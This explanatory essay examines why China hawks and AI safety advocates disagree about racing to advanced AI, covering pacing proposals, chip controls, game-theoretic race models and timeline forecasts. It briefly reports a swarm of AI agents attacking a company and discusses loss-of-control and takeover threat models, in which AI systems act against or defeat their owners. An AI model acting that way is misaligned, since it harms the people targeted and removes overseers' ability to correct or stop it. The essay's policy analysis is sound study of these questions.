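# Why China Hawks and AI Safety Advocates Disagree About Racing to Advanced AI

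## Who disagrees about racing, and what a crux is

The debate over racing is about how fast the United States should build its most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems. China hawks in this debate fear above all that the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) will control the strongest AI and use it to dominate other countries. Most of them want American companies to stay ahead by moving as fast as they can. AI safety advocates fear above all that humans will lose control of AI systems, whoever builds them, and they want development to go slower or more safely. The argument goes back several years, but it entered national politics in September 2026, when the heads of several leading American AI companies asked for a slower pace and President Donald Trump turned them down.

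### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most or all cognitive work at least as well as people. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. The step from AGI to superintelligence might be short, because a system that can do all cognitive work can also do AI research. Researchers call it recursive self-improvement when AI systems build their successors, which then build their own.

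Companies train AI models instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, so they learn what a model will do mainly by testing it. Alignment is the work of making a system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. A misaligned system that people can switch off is a nuisance or a scandal. Loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them, is worse, and it requires capability as well as misalignment. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could have done catastrophic damage.

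The "frontier" is the set of most capable models at a given moment. Racing means developing AI as fast as possible to be ahead of a rival, and accepting less time for safety work as a result. A pause means stopping frontier development for a time, whether in one country or in several by agreement. Pacing means deliberately going slower than one could, without stopping. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it more exactly as controlling when AIs above a specified capability level appear in a given jurisdiction. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* notes that a company that holds back a finished model for months of tests is not pacing, because the delay does not slow the growth of capabilities.

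### What makes a disagreement a crux

A person's belief is a crux if changing their mind about it would also change their conclusion. Suppose a couple is looking at a used car. He wants to buy it, but she doesn't, because she thinks the gearbox is failing. She also finds the colour ugly, while he likes it. If a mechanic shows her that the gearbox is sound and she then agrees to buy the car, the gearbox was her crux. The colour was not, so arguing about it would not have brought them closer to a decision. The gearbox need not be his crux too. He might think the car is cheap enough to buy even if he had to replace the gearbox, so the mechanic's findings would not change his mind.

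A good deal of the argument about racing is over points that wouldn't change either side's position. Scott Alexander, a blogger on the safety side, grants in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that the more important AI turns out to be, the more it matters that the free world gets it first. He still favours safety rules because he thinks their effect on the race is "so small that even the sign is uncertain". More detail about Chinese surveillance therefore wouldn't change his mind, but evidence that safety rules would set the United States back a year might.

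A hawk who raises his estimate of the chance of losing control of AI from 2% to 4% will probably still favor racing, but at 40% he might not. A new estimate changes his decision only if it crosses a threshold, which depends on his other beliefs.

### More than two camps

Some hawks expect superintelligence and want to race because of it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays. He thought AGI was plausible by 2027, with superintelligence soon after, and concluded that the United States had to get there first and secure its labs against Chinese espionage. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent holds a fairly similar view. He described Anthropic's Mythos model to Congress as a step toward AGI (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*), and said at the same hearing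 that "it does matter whether the good guys or the bad guys have this" (Yeni Şafak, *US balancing AI innovation and safety in race with China*).

Other hawks treat AI as a very important technology of a familiar kind. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, speaks of an "AI industrial revolution". In his Senate testimony, *AI and the American Dream* (2026), he worries about precision warfare against named individuals and about governments that can track and coerce each citizen. The danger he describes is a state with too much power, and his argument does not involve superintelligence. If superintelligence turned out to be impossible, his case would still hold, but Aschenbrenner's would lose most of its urgency.

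Accelerationists want fast development and little regulation for its own sake, and they cite China as a reason. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, is the clearest example. In August 2026 he called a proposed regulator that would test models before release a "DMV for AI", after the American motor-vehicle offices known for long queues. "China's gonna win if we do this", he said, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026). Sacks has also said that the US leads by only six to nine months, so "every month counts", as quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Yet the administration he served allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chip to China in July 2025 and approved the stronger H200 that December. People who favour such sales argue that American chips should win market share in China, and that export bans only push China to build its own. Feith replies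 that China's drive for self-reliance began before the bans, and that chips sold to Chinese firms help them train better models and sell AI infrastructure to third countries. Hawks and accelerationists therefore oppose each other on chip sales, even though both talk of beating China.

Safety advocates disagree about whether a pause must include China. Many want a treaty. PauseAI, an activist group that Astral Codex Ten calls the most extreme of its kind, mainly asks for an international pause agreement that China would also sign. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes the full text of an example agreement and acknowledges that it would give up the American lead, risk leaks of sensitive information during verification, and hurt industry and financial markets. The proposal rests on the judgment that racing to superintelligence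 is more dangerous than all of these drawbacks.

Others want the United States to start alone. The AI Futures Project put an international deal first in an earlier plan, but now thinks it may be good to start with domestic rules and extend them abroad later. Part of its reason is that slower American progress would slow Chinese companies too, because they would have weaker American models to learn from. ChinaTalk similarly concludes that the US could regulate without necessarily needing an agreement with Beijing. In Congress, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders go much further, with a bill to permanently outlaw superintelligent AI.

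Many people fit none of these camps because their view depends on what happens next. In 2026, more than 1,300 employees of American frontier companies signed an open letter asking the government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development. They were asking for the ability to slow down, which is a smaller request than asking for a slowdown now. Fist and Khan take a similar position in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, written for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. They want policies that would do little harm if the risk proved overblown.

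### The hard case of Dario Amodei

Most of the politicians were replying to Amodei's essay of September 2026. He writes that a pause made little sense when activists first proposed one in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones of that time. He changed his mind about speed partly because, he argues, AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, now that AI helps to build AI. The Hugging Face attack also changed his mind by showing him what a misaligned swarm could do. He thinks that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the risk.

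He proposes three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
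3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, China included.

Amodei is cautious about the third step. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) describes his ladder of possible agreements, which rises from bans on certain dangerous uses, through joint testing and a global standards body, to a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He thinks a broad agreement to slow all AI development would be much harder because the temptation to cheat would be enormous. He wants any agreement either to have strong verification or to be so limited that cheating would bring no existential military advantage.

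The same essay proposes policies that any hawk would recognise. Amodei wants democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", a phrase that NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* traces to the Biden administration. He would deny China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, stop smuggling and remote access to data centres, and protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. He had already written, after the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American investors in January 2025, that its releases made export controls "even more existentially important", as ChinaTalk quoted him. Anthropic also argues, in a paper about 2028, that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for the CCP to catch up.

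Amodei is both a China hawk and an AI safety advocate in the ordinary sense of each label, and the two positions are more compatible than they first appear. Chip controls extend the American lead over China, and pacing uses up some of it. By Amodei's account, American companies can slow down only as far as that lead allows before Chinese projects move ahead. Unlike Trump, he wants to use part of the lead for safety. The size of the lead therefore seems to be a crux for him, because if it shrank to nothing, he would lose his argument for pacing without China.

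The second essay followed on 30 November. In Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he calls a halt or pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and people can build AI safely. If Anthropic ever came to doubt the last of these, he adds, it would stop. He then outlines a federal law with five elements. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) gives the details:

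- Companies assess the risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally.
- Independent testers examine models, and the government can block unsafe ones.
- Embedded evaluators work inside the companies.
- A new model waits, possibly for 60 to 90 days, before it may help to develop its successor.
- Companies meet safety thresholds before they advance further.

Anthropic has voluntarily delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a field where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic also bars a new frontier model from research on its successors for 14 days, with an exemption for safety work. That is less than a quarter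 of the period Amodei wants Congress to require of everyone, which suggests how far a company will go while its competitors are free to continue.

It is less clear how much of Amodei's opposition to a pause depends on China. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the safety blogger thezvi asks Amodei to say whether he would welcome an indefinite pause that bound every relevant party, and presumes that he would not. The question is a good test because, if the answer is no, a signed and verified treaty with Beijing would remove one of Amodei's three reasons without changing his conclusion.

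### The political reply

Trump answered the September essay within two days, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). He added that the only guardrail AI needs is "a strong and smart president" (Chitwood, *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed*, 2026). Safety advocates would say that nobody wins the race if the winner cannot control what it has built, and his reply assumes that it can.

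House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that Congress must resist "some sort of emergency moratorium" because, he said, China would overtake the United States (Phifer, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*, 2026). But Amodei had not asked for a moratorium; he had written that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". On NBC the same day, though, Johnson called for strict regulation to keep AI from getting out of control, as long as it did not smother innovation (Infobae, *El presidente de la Cámara de Representantes de EEUU alertó*, 2026). That is close to what Amodei wants, and the two differ mainly over who should act first and how soon.

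Bessent had already called China getting ahead America's biggest AI risk in June, according to the headline of Seth (2026), *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. In September he made a different argument against the slowdown, telling the House Financial Services Committee that the companies were offering to slow down in return for a waiver of liability and that Congress should refuse. FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* shows that the request in Amodei's essay was narrower: a waiver for "certain kinds of safety conversations" while the industry worked out voluntary standards. Bessent's charge had some basis, since OpenAI had earlier backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harms from AI. In his November essay, though, Amodei opposed any weakening of existing liability. He and Bessent agree that AI companies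 should pay for the harm they cause, but disagree about whether the threat of paying is enough. Someone who fears losing control of AI can hardly think it is, since the courts might not survive to award damages.

El Balad's *وزير الخزانة الأمريكي* reports that by October Bessent was calling the warnings exaggerated and telling companies that wanted a slowdown to slow down. International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026) reports that he also conceded that greater cooperation with China was desirable. The administration did agree with Beijing on a channel for reporting AI incidents, and Trump joined technology executives in a non-binding accord that favours independent auditors over new federal rules. Amodei praised the incident channel and wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to his own embedded evaluators.

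### Anthropic's commercial interest

Anthropic stands to gain from some of the rules it proposes. It went public on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, the largest stock-market debut in history according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The second essay appeared eleven days later, while Google was releasing a series of strong Gemini 4 models. Sacks accuses the company of regulatory capture, meaning it would write rules its smaller competitors cannot afford to follow.

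His most specific charge is that Anthropic's lobbyists want the law to cover any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, although frontier models now use about 10²⁷, a hundred times as many. A start-up that adapted an openly available model above the 10²⁵ threshold might then have to meet all of the law's requirements. OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?* describes the accusation and largely agrees with it.

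If the claim about the threshold is accurate, it is a strong objection to that clause but a much weaker one to the case for pacing, which would still hold with the threshold set at 10²⁷. Anthropic is also delaying its next model and arguing for keeping its own liability intact, which a company that only wanted to please its new shareholders would not obviously do. However, its smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and thezvi observes that the outside evaluators have not received quite the employee-like access that the company promised. Readers have good reason to check Amodei's claims against other people's evidence. Chipmakers that want to sell to China and companies that would rather not face regulation also have interests on the other side.

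### Where hawks and safety advocates agree

Hawks and safety advocates agree most on chips. Feith asked the Senate to pass six bills, including the three that Amodei endorsed in November. The AI Overwatch Act would put export limits on the most capable chips into law. The MATCH Act would press allies such as Japan and the Netherlands to withhold chipmaking equipment, and the Chip Security Act would require manufacturers to add features that help detect smuggling. thezvi, who is far more worried about superintelligence than Feith appears to be, supports all three based on what he knows of them. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice in fields such as AI safety, argues that China could not keep up without American help and that this weakens the case against slowing down.

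They also agree that laboratories should guard their models against theft. Hawks worry that stolen weights would give China the lead without its having to develop the models itself. Safety advocates also worry that a stolen model would run without its developer's safeguards, and that a company whose rivals can catch up through theft has less time to be careful. UA.News reports that Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computer clusters to guard against theft. Distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, draws similar complaints. Bessent calls "distillation" a polite term for stealing, Feith wants a law against it, and Amodei asks the government to prevent unauthorized distillation.

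They support the same policy for different reasons. Feith wants to withhold chips so that the United States stays ahead, and Amodei wants to withhold them so that it can go slower, while the treaty would eventually require it to give up the lead altogether. For now, these differences hardly affect how any of them would vote on a chip bill. Resistance to chip controls has come more from the administration. According to NDTV, it has kept its controls on the most advanced chips but has been open to selling H200s, and by September it had held back from tougher measures against smuggling in Southeast Asia, partly because Beijing can retaliate by restricting the rare earths that American weapons need.

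## The argument for racing and the calculation behind it

Chip controls can give the United States a lead, but they don't settle how fast it should then develop AI. In 2024, the top recommendation of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security*. Most calls to race rest on a similar argument, though few people spell out every step.

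### The seven premises

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) oppose racing but try to state the case for it fairly. They say it rests on four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon, whoever controls it first gets a decisive strategic advantage, a country's security depends on who controls it first, and some rival is racing or probably will. A decisive strategic advantage, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a superiority large enough to dominate the world.

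These assumptions explain why a country would want to win. They don't yet show that it should race, because racing has costs and there may be other options. Adding those gives an argument with seven premises:

1. Very powerful AI may come soon.
2. Whoever has it first gains lasting dominance.
3. China seeks it and would not stop if the United States slowed down.
4. Slowing down would lose the American lead.
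5. Racing adds little risk of losing control of AI.
6. Authoritarian dominance is bad enough to justify the risk that racing adds.
7. No enforceable agreement to slow down together is available.

Therefore the United States should race.

The conclusion depends especially on the claim about lasting dominance. Without it, coming second would be a setback the United States could recover from, and few people would risk losing control of AI to avoid that. Hawks like Feith, who expect an industrial revolution and don't rely on superintelligence, can do without this claim, but their argument then supports only strong industry and wide adoption of AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't count that as racing, since a race has a finish line and "there is no GDP race".

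The claims about China's intentions and the American lead together imply that American restraint makes a Chinese victory more likely. The argument fails if either claim is false. If China had no interest in superintelligence, it would not build it first, however slowly American companies moved. And if the United States were five years ahead, it could spend two of those years on safety and still win.

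The argument also depends on judging authoritarian dominance bad enough to justify the added risk. Finally, it holds only if there is no enforceable agreement, because an agreement could offer the safety of going slower without the danger of falling behind.

The other two premises strengthen the case but are not essential to it. Someone who thinks racing adds a great deal of risk can still favour it if they think Chinese dominance would be terrible enough. Short timelines matter mostly because they make the choice urgent. If superintelligence were thirty years away, slowing down for a year now would hardly affect who got there first. Short timelines also support the safety side's argument, since they leave less time to make AI safe.

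Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention other arguments that supporters of racing make. Benefits such as cures for diseases would arrive sooner. Alignment researchers would have stronger models to study and to use in their work, which might reduce the risk that racing adds. And if AI begins to improve itself rapidly, a small lead could become a large one.

### Putting numbers on the choice

Whether the added risk is worth taking is a question about amounts, so it helps to write it as a sum. Let a controlled, US-led outcome be worth 1 and loss of control 0. Authoritarian dominance is worth a. Someone who thinks it lies halfway between the two would set a at 0.5, and someone who thinks it is worse than losing control would make a negative. Let w be the chance that the United States is first, u the chance that its AI then escapes control, and c the same chance for China's AI if China is first.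 The expected value of a strategy, meaning its average value weighted by probability, is

w(1 − u) + (1 − w)(1 − c)a

The first part covers cases where the United States arrives first and keeps control, and the second covers cases where China does. Loss of control is worth 0, so it adds nothing.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that racing gives the United States a 90% chance of being first but a 20% chance of losing control of what it builds, while pacing lowers these to 70% and 5%. Suppose also that China's AI escapes 20% of the time in either case and that a is 0.3.

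| | Controlled, US-led | Authoritarian dominance | Loss of control | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Racing | 72% | 8% | 20% | 0.744 |
| Pacing | 66.5% | 24% | 9.5% | 0.737 |

Pacing halves the chance of losing control but triples the chance of authoritarian dominance, and racing scores higher by less than 0.01. Small changes to the inputs reverse the result. Pacing wins if the United States' chance of being first under pacing is above about 0.71 instead of 0.7. It also wins, by 0.761 to 0.752, if a, the value assigned to authoritarian dominance, is 0.4. Racing wins easily, by 0.64 to 0.425, if a is −1, which puts authoritarian dominance as far below loss of control as a good outcome is above it.

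Rearranging the formula makes the trade clearer. Racing is better when

(rise in w) × [(1 − u) − (1 − c)a] > (w under pacing) × (rise in u)

where the u in square brackets is the one for racing. The left side is the gain from racing: a higher chance of being first, multiplied by how much better an American first place is than a Chinese one. The right side is the cost, which is the extra risk of losing control in cases where the United States would have come first anyway. In the example the gain is 0.2 × 0.56, or 0.112, and the cost is 0.7 × 0.15, or 0.105.

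A very low opinion of the CCP is therefore not enough to justify racing. If pacing lowered the American chance of being first only from 90% to 85%, pacing would still score higher than racing, 0.69 to 0.64, even if a were −1. This case fits Alexander's view that safety rules barely affect the race.

If both countries agreed to slow down together, the United States might keep its 90% chance of being first and also get the 5% risk. With the other numbers unchanged, an agreement that held would be worth 0.879 to someone with a at 0.3 and 0.775 to someone with a at −1, so both should prefer it to racing. They differ over how reliable it has to be. Suppose a failed agreement leaves the United States where pacing alone would have left it. The person with a at 0.3 should then sign if the agreement has better than a 5% chance of holding, whereas the person with a at −1 needs about 61%. A hawk can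 therefore reject a treaty that a safety advocate would accept, even if they agree on how likely China is to cheat.

### What the formula leaves out

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn of three dangers: being overtaken, war, and loss of control. The formula has no term for war. Countries can't count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles, so two countries might each believe they would win a war. A country that feared falling behind for good might attack while it still could. As AI shortens the time for decisions in a crisis, governments may also hand more of their nuclear decision-making to machines.

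Some analysts also worry that AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers well enough to make a nuclear first strike feasible. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could prevent this, but Rendall and colleagues point out that even an unjustified fear could make states quick to attack.

In the example, pacing would be slightly better than racing if racing raised the risk of a war as bad as losing control by one percentage point. An increase of that size is plausible. According to AI Frontiers, President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two. But pacing also carries some risk of war, for instance if the United States saw that China was about to overtake it.

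The formula also leaves out misuse. If someone used a perfectly controlled American system to design a biological weapon, the outcome would still count as a full success under the formula. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that even if the first AGI runs safely, misuse, or misalignment in a more powerful successor, could come much later.

An American victory might also go badly for Americans. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the few people controlling a superintelligence would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as their country had over its rivals, which would make a coup far more likely to succeed. Racing adds to this danger because a fast, secret project leaves little room for public oversight. Anyone who takes this risk seriously should value a controlled, US-led outcome below 1. If its value falls equally under both strategies,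 pacing comes out ahead in the example once that value drops below about 0.87.

### Races as games

The formula treats China's behaviour as fixed, but each government bases its choices partly on what it expects the other to do. Game theory studies such choices. Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player can do better by changing only their own choice.

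*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a given capability and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works without a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity", so high enmity means a low *a*.

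Their formulas give the following risks of disaster in equilibrium when capability can vary between teams by as much as safety can:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everybody knows every team's capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% |

More enmity and more teams make disaster more likely. More surprisingly, the teams are safest when none of them knows how capable any team is, including itself. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level equals its lead divided by its enmity, up to complete safety. A team that is barely ahead therefore takes hardly any precautions. Amodei makes much the same point when he says that American companies can slow down only as far as their lead permits.

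The model also creates a difficulty for the seven premises. The more each side fears the other's victory, the less care it takes over safety, so the fear that seems to justify racing also makes racing more dangerous. A hawk who lowers a should therefore raise u as well. It is unclear how far this applies to the most pessimistic hawks, because Armstrong and colleagues exclude teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

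*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, reduces the problem to two countries with one choice each. A country can develop AGI at a baseline speed, or it can accelerate and give less priority to reducing risk. The first to build AGI receives A, and the other receives B, the benefit of adopting the technology later. At equal speeds, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is below a half. If either accelerates, both bear a shared loss from the danger, written here as K to distinguish it from the c above.

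Everything then depends on whether (0.5 − x)(A − B) is larger than K. The left side is what a country gains in expectation by accelerating while its rival doesn't. Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.2, which makes the left side 2.4. A country's payoffs are then:

| | K = 1 | K = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither accelerates | 6 | 6 |
| It accelerates alone | 7.4 | 4.4 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 2 |
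| Only its rival accelerates | 2.6 | −0.4 |

When K is 1, accelerating is the better choice whatever the rival does. Both countries therefore accelerate and get 5 each, although they would have got 6 each if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a simple promise to hold back won't solve it, because each country does better by breaking the promise. When K is 4, accelerating is the better choice only if the rival also accelerates, which makes this a coordination game. Mutual restraint is then as stable as mutual acceleration and better for both countries, so they need enough trust to reach it.

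A country should not hold back in either case while its rival accelerates. But Abraham and colleagues get this result by assuming that the shared cost is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Under that assumption, a country that slows down alone loses ground without becoming any safer. They list this as a limitation of their model, and the assumption is hard to accept for a country that is well ahead. If the first AGI will probably be American, its safety depends mainly on how careful Americans are.

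Governments can also change course, so Abraham and colleagues let the game repeat. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, repetition doesn't lead to cooperation. Neither player has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the start. If nobody knows when the game will end, the threat of future punishment can keep both players cooperating. AGI complicates this because its arrival ends the game. The RAND researchers therefore assume that AGI has a fixed chance of arriving in each round and that both countries receive interim returns until it does.

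Suppose both countries agree to go slowly, and each will accelerate permanently if the other cheats. If the interim returns are the same at every speed, the agreement holds in the example with K at 1 as long as AGI has less than about a 42% chance of arriving in any one round. A cheat gets only one round's head start before both countries face the danger of a race. In practice, a round lasts about as long as it takes to notice cheating, so better monitoring shortens it and makes cooperation easier to sustain. Cooperation becomes harder as AGI gets closer. It also becomes harder if accelerating earns more money along the way, as it may well do for companies whose customers want the strongest model.

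Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop the assumption that one side's caution is useless alone. In their model the risk depends on the winner's own precautions, as it does in the formula above. They assume that pausing removes the risk entirely and that racing leaves a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. Depending on how bad loss of control is, how much winning is worth and how far apart the countries are, they find four possible situations:

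- In "Safe Harmony", both countries pause whatever the other does.
- In "Trust", each pauses only if the other does.
- In "Preemption", both race.
- In "Subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard races.

Hawks fear subversion. Suppose a leader would win 88% of the time at equal speeds. If it pauses and the laggard sprints, the laggard's chance of winning rises from 12% to 38%. If the winner takes everything and both countries are fairly sure superintelligence is possible, the formulas of Roussel and colleagues, converted to the scale used above, imply that the leader should pause anyway once a is above about 0.57. The laggard should keep racing unless a, which for the laggard is the value of the leader's victory, is above about 0.78. Between those values, the leader should pause while the laggard keeps racing. If the two countries were level, neither should pause alone unless a were at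 least 0.9.

A large lead therefore makes it much more reasonable to slow down alone. The exact thresholds deserve little weight, since the paper is an unreviewed preprint and no real pause would remove all risk. Its model also excludes cases where a rival's victory is worse than loss of control, so it too leaves out the hawk with a negative a.

### Whether racing defeats its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman claim that the usual reasons for racing are reasons not to race. They reach this conclusion by accepting, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival.

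If China expected American superintelligence to leave it defenceless, it would have good reason to attack first. It might strike data centres or chip factories with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping to keep the war limited. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this danger. The first is that China doesn't understand what is at stake, in which case it wouldn't be racing and the United States would have no reason to race either. The second is that the project stays secret, but it would be too large to hide. The third is that China thinks it could win, in which case the race would be so close that neither side would have time for safety.

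The military advantage also makes loss of control more serious, because a system that could defeat any army could defeat its owner's. Katzke and Futerman think it also makes loss of control more likely. Other countries could keep up with gradual progress, so a decisive advantage probably requires a sudden leap in capability, which would give researchers little time to adapt their methods of control.

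Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries are in a trust dilemma, which has the same structure as RAND's coordination game. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country and mutual racing is worth 1. If only one country races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. This is why they believe verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

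In another example from the same paper, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers equally disastrous. Katzke and Futerman accept that a government concerned with its own survival would go ahead. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China wouldn't build superintelligence, compared with about 11% in the earlier example. The thresholds differ so much because in the first example, racing is nearly worthless even for the winner, while in the second it goes well nine times out of ten. The decision therefore depends on how dangerous racing is, and Katzke and Futerman explicitly take no position on how likely loss of control is.

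So they haven't shown that racing is self-defeating. They do show that two of the premises are in tension, because the more sudden and overwhelming the advantage from superintelligence would be, the harder it is to believe that racing adds little risk. But a more overwhelming advantage also makes it worse to come second. In the illustrative calculation, raising the risk from racing from 20% to 21% puts pacing ahead, by 0.737 to 0.735. If coming second is also worse, with *a* falling from 0.3 to 0.2, racing comes out ahead again, by 0.727 to 0.713.

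The argument about war has a similar limit. China would fear the prospect of American superintelligence, so a United States that approached it slowly, with its lead intact, might look just as threatening as one that raced. The danger of a preventive attack is a strong reason for both countries to hold back together, but a weaker one for the United States to slow down alone.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue against racing by correcting the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma. In the initial version, each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a country that races alone gets 4 and leaves its rival with 0. They lower the 2 to 1 because a race is dangerous, and the 4 to 3 because winning may not bring dominance. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true of strict dominance, because a country whose rival holds back now gets 3 either way. But a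 country whose rival races still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so with these payoffs racing never does worse and sometimes does better.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's stronger argument is that racing can change the rival's choice. A country that races convinces its rival that restraint is hopeless, and a government that believes a race is inevitable may start one. They don't say whether the United States should race if China were certain to race no matter what, but they think nobody can be certain of that.

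## Timelines, and whether being first gives lasting dominance

People who argue about racing often treat three separate questions as one: when AGI will arrive, how fast it will then improve, and whether its first owner will gain a decisive strategic advantage. Answering one does not answer the others. AGI could arrive in 2028 and improve so slowly that several countries have it before any of them can do much with it. Or it could arrive in 2045 and lead to superintelligence within months. Even superintelligence might not bring dominance if other countries' nuclear weapons still protected them.

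The argument for racing has premises about when advanced AI will arrive and whether being first gives lasting dominance, but none about how fast AI will improve in between. That speed largely determines how much of an advantage a lead of a few months gives.

### When AGI might arrive

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) is among the faster forecasts. It predicts when AI companies will have an "automated coder", meaning AI good enough that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, the group had shortened its forecasts slightly again.

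Kokotajlo estimates that AI now makes engineers at the leading companies about twice as fast, that this gain doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. The gain over unaided speed would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19. That takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which leads to the spring of 2028.

Nobody knows the current speed-up very well. Anthropic's employees estimated it at about fourfold in an April survey, while the research organisation METR measured only 1.04 to 1.2 times in a study whose result it thinks is too low. But even if the true figure were 1.04, the same calculation would only move the date to 2030. The forecast depends much more on whether the gain keeps doubling. It also assumes that AI develops as fast as technically feasible, so a deliberate slowdown would delay the automated coder without proving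 the forecasters wrong.

The AI Futures Project separately estimates the time from an automated coder, which is not yet AGI, to AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In its August revision, the project judged a very fast jump less likely than before, because a better algorithm helps only after somebody has trained a model with it. But Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, thinks a gap of more than five years is also quite unlikely once AI starts to automate the design and production of chips.

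At the slow end, Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) claims that scaling "seems to have hit a wall" but gives no date. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection she produced with Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, or roughly between 2040 and 2055. A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, which Rendall and colleagues cite, estimated a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047.

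Later data has undermined the evidence in the February 2026 Brookings article. The AI Futures Project reports that in August the best models were still gaining about 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Progress therefore hadn't plateaued, though a steady rise doesn't show that AGI is near.

### Why timelines cut both ways

If AGI is two years away, China has little time to replace the American chips it can't buy, and an American lead of several months is a large share of the time left. Such a short timeline favors the United States in a race, but it also leaves very little time to solve alignment or negotiate with Beijing.

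If AGI is twenty years away, China may well be making its own advanced chips by then, and today's US lead will hardly matter. Researchers would have time to learn how to control much stronger systems, and the US and Chinese governments would have time to build some trust. News that AGI was near would therefore alarm both China hawks and safety advocates without bringing them closer to agreement.

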